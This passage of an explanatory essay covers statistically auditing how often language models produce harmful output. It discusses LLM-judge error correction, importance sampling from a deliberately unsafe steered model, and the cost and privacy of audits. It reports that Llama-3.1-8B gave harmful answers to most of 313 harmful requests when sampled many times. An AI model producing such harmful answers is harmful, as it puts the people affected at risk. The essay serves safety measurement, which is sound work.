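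These methods need enough human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, because earlier research found that prediction-powered inference could do worse than using human labels alone when there were very few of them. That minimum is far too low for rare harms, because at the new version's rate of 0.6%, a sample of 15 would contain no harmful output 91% of the time.

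A developer might save labour by measuring the grader's errors on one version and reusing the result for the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a correction can carry over to new data if, in essence, the grader's errors depend only on the true label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when this assumption fails. It measures graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In its tests, sharing a correction between two models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

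Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's score for each model, and the difference between them, before relying on a shared correction. Checking whether a shared correction is appropriate requires human labels for outputs from both models, so it saves less labeling. Safety training changes the style of answers, so a developer should expect to label outputs from before and after training.

### Very rare harms

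If one output in a million is harmful, even a well-designed audit will usually find no harmful outputs. A developer can instead estimate how likely the model is to answer a particular prompt harmfully. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always output its most likely next word, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

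Taking 10,000 samples for every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from it, and weighted each answer by:

probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe model

An answer that the unsafe model is 100 times as likely to give as the model being tested counts as one hundredth of an answer. This weighting method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

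The result is a probability for one prompt, not a harmful-output rate. Ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a developer would need many real prompts to estimate the rate. Replay could supply them, but a random sample might still miss the few prompts that account for most of the harm. Angell and colleagues leave estimates for realistic everyday prompts to future work.

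They also forecast the worst case among new prompts, meaning the highest probability of a harmful answer. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Estimates from 30% of their reworded requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both parts. This makes the test easier than predicting the worst case for new kinds of request.

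The method needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has but outsiders often don't. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering, and a language model judged the harm. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) instead aims to find as many failures as possible by sampling further from prompts that looked safe at first. A developer can use those failures to decide what to fix, but the number found doesn't estimate how common failures are.

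### What an audit costs

The worked example uses 113,500 reviews across both versions. At a minute each, they would take about 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Reviewers would spend most of that time on harmless outputs, since they read about 500 unflagged outputs for every harmful one they find.

Dobi and colleagues report that automated labelling cut Pinterest's cost per label by about 95% and allowed daily measurements instead of monthly or quarterly ones. People now check only a sample of the labels, so fewer of them have to look at disturbing content. But the sample has to be large enough to measure the false positive rate, which matters most when violations are rare.

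Random audits also raise privacy concerns, which are harder to resolve by spending more. Staff have a reason to read flagged outputs, but an audit mostly exposes conversations in which nobody did anything suspicious. Pinterest's reviewers see posts, which are usually less private than conversations with a chatbot. A developer can limit the intrusion by removing identifying details, keeping the sample for a short time, or having an automated grader read most of it.

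Where retention rules prevent any review, the developer can only bound the effect for that part of the traffic. In the earlier example, consumers sent 60% of traffic, and an audit could show that harm among them fell by 0.30 points. Businesses whose outputs nobody could read sent the other 40%. If the developer can defend a range of −0.30 to +0.10 points for the effect among businesses, the whole-traffic effect lies between −0.30 and −0.14. An audit of consumer traffic alone can therefore be enough to show that the training helped overall, provided that separate evidence supports the range for businesses, such as a replay of test conversations that resemble theirs.
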